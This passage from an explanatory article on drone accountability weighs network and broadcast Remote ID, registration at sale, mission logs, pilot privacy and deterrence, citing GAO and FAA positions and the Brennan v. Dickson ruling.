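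Delivery companies and other commercial users still want networked data, mainly to manage traffic. They told GAO that a broadcast isn't enough for that. But representatives of one industry group said companies were generally unwilling to build a network system alongside the broadcast, partly because the signals can interfere with each other. The FAA told GAO in May 2026 that its coming rule on long-distance flights would provide a way forward.

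Network Remote ID would be most useful for tracing lawful fleets, where one coordinator may be directing twenty drones from another city. It could link all twenty to the same company within seconds, while broadcast Remote ID would give police twenty serial numbers to look up. It would do little to trace drones that never connect, and it could lose track of lawful ones wherever mobile coverage is poor.

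Owners now register their drones themselves, so a serial number can't identify a buyer who never registered. Registration at sale would require shops to check the buyer's identity and record the serial number, so investigators could trace a recovered drone at least to its first buyer. A register shared between shops would also reveal large purchases that no single shop would find unusual, such as fifty drones bought from ten shops.

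Registration at sale would become less useful for finding the operator each time a drone changed hands, because buyers might not report private sales and thieves wouldn't register stolen drones. Home-built drones may never have had a serial number. The shop's record also shows who paid, and that could be the operator's parent or employer. Registration would probably help most with impulsive attackers who buy new drones from ordinary shops, the same people a manufacturer's cap would affect.

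Mission logs come closer to proving who gave the command. A useful log would record which account gave each instruction, when, and to which drones. If one order sends out a hundred drones, a single entry could connect the operator to all of them. The FAA's draft rule on long-distance flights would require basic flight records.

A log identifies an account, so investigators still have to show who was using it. Shared passwords and stolen logins make that difficult. An employee who misuses a fleet may also try to delete the evidence, so the company has good reason to keep a copy that its operators can't edit. An attacker who writes the control software has no reason to keep a log.

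### The privacy objection

Remote ID, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate", can show anyone nearby with a suitable phone where the pilot is, which a car's number plate can't do for its driver. This worries many pilots, who may be alone and looking at a screen while they fly. The broadcast doesn't include a name, but if someone is flying from their own garden, their position reveals their home address.

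Supporters reply that people who fly drones over others should be accountable for it, and that a neighbour or an airport worker may need to find a pilot before police can arrive. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to the rule in *Brennan v. Dickson*. It held that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone system during a flight in the open air. The court did not rule out later challenges to how the authorities use the information.

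That reply is more convincing for a short-range signal than for a permanent archive. A broadcast reaches only people nearby, and lasts only as long as the flight unless somebody records it. A national database could show, years later, which journalists had filmed a protest or which farms a surveyor had visited. It could also leak, and the faulty permission check that gave one man access to about 7,000 robot vacuums would be far more serious in a system that held every drone pilot's movements.

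Session IDs are one reasonable compromise, because they make it harder for a stranger to follow one drone from flight to flight. Another is a law that requires a warrant to search records of old flights but allows an immediate lookup for a drone over an airport. The law could also order companies to delete routine records after, say, 90 days. The investigation in Denmark took nine months, well past that limit, but police in such a case could request the relevant records in the first week and keep only those.

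Hiding the control position from everyone except police would protect pilots better, but thousands of police agencies would need decryption keys or some other special access. Many of those agencies knew little about the present system in 2024. If they couldn't read the position in time, they would lose the most useful part of the signal.

### Before and after an attack

Remote ID can deter people who have something to lose and expect the police to find them. Someone who wants to film a football match from above may well decide not to fly if they know an officer can see where the controller is. Remote ID is much less of a deterrent to someone who doesn't care about arrest or who will be in another country. Germany has found operators in only isolated cases, so the prospect of being caught there won't deter many people.

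A higher ratio of drones to operators could weaken the fear of arrest as a deterrent by keeping the operator away from the scene. But a lone operator is responsible for every drone and can't hope to escape blame among others, as one of a hundred pilots might. Whether that matters depends on how likely the operator thinks arrest is, which may have little to do with how good the records are.

An attack that wasn't deterred still leaves evidence, and investigators have weeks to compare serial numbers, purchases and logs. Finding the operator could prevent a second attack. A record of the signals around an airport could also help to show whether a sighting was a lawful drone, though an empty record wouldn't prove that no drone was there. Police in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern have equipment for acting against drones that somebody has already spotted, and the state is now working with an institute at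 Stralsund's university of applied sciences to build a reliable picture of drone flights over a large area.
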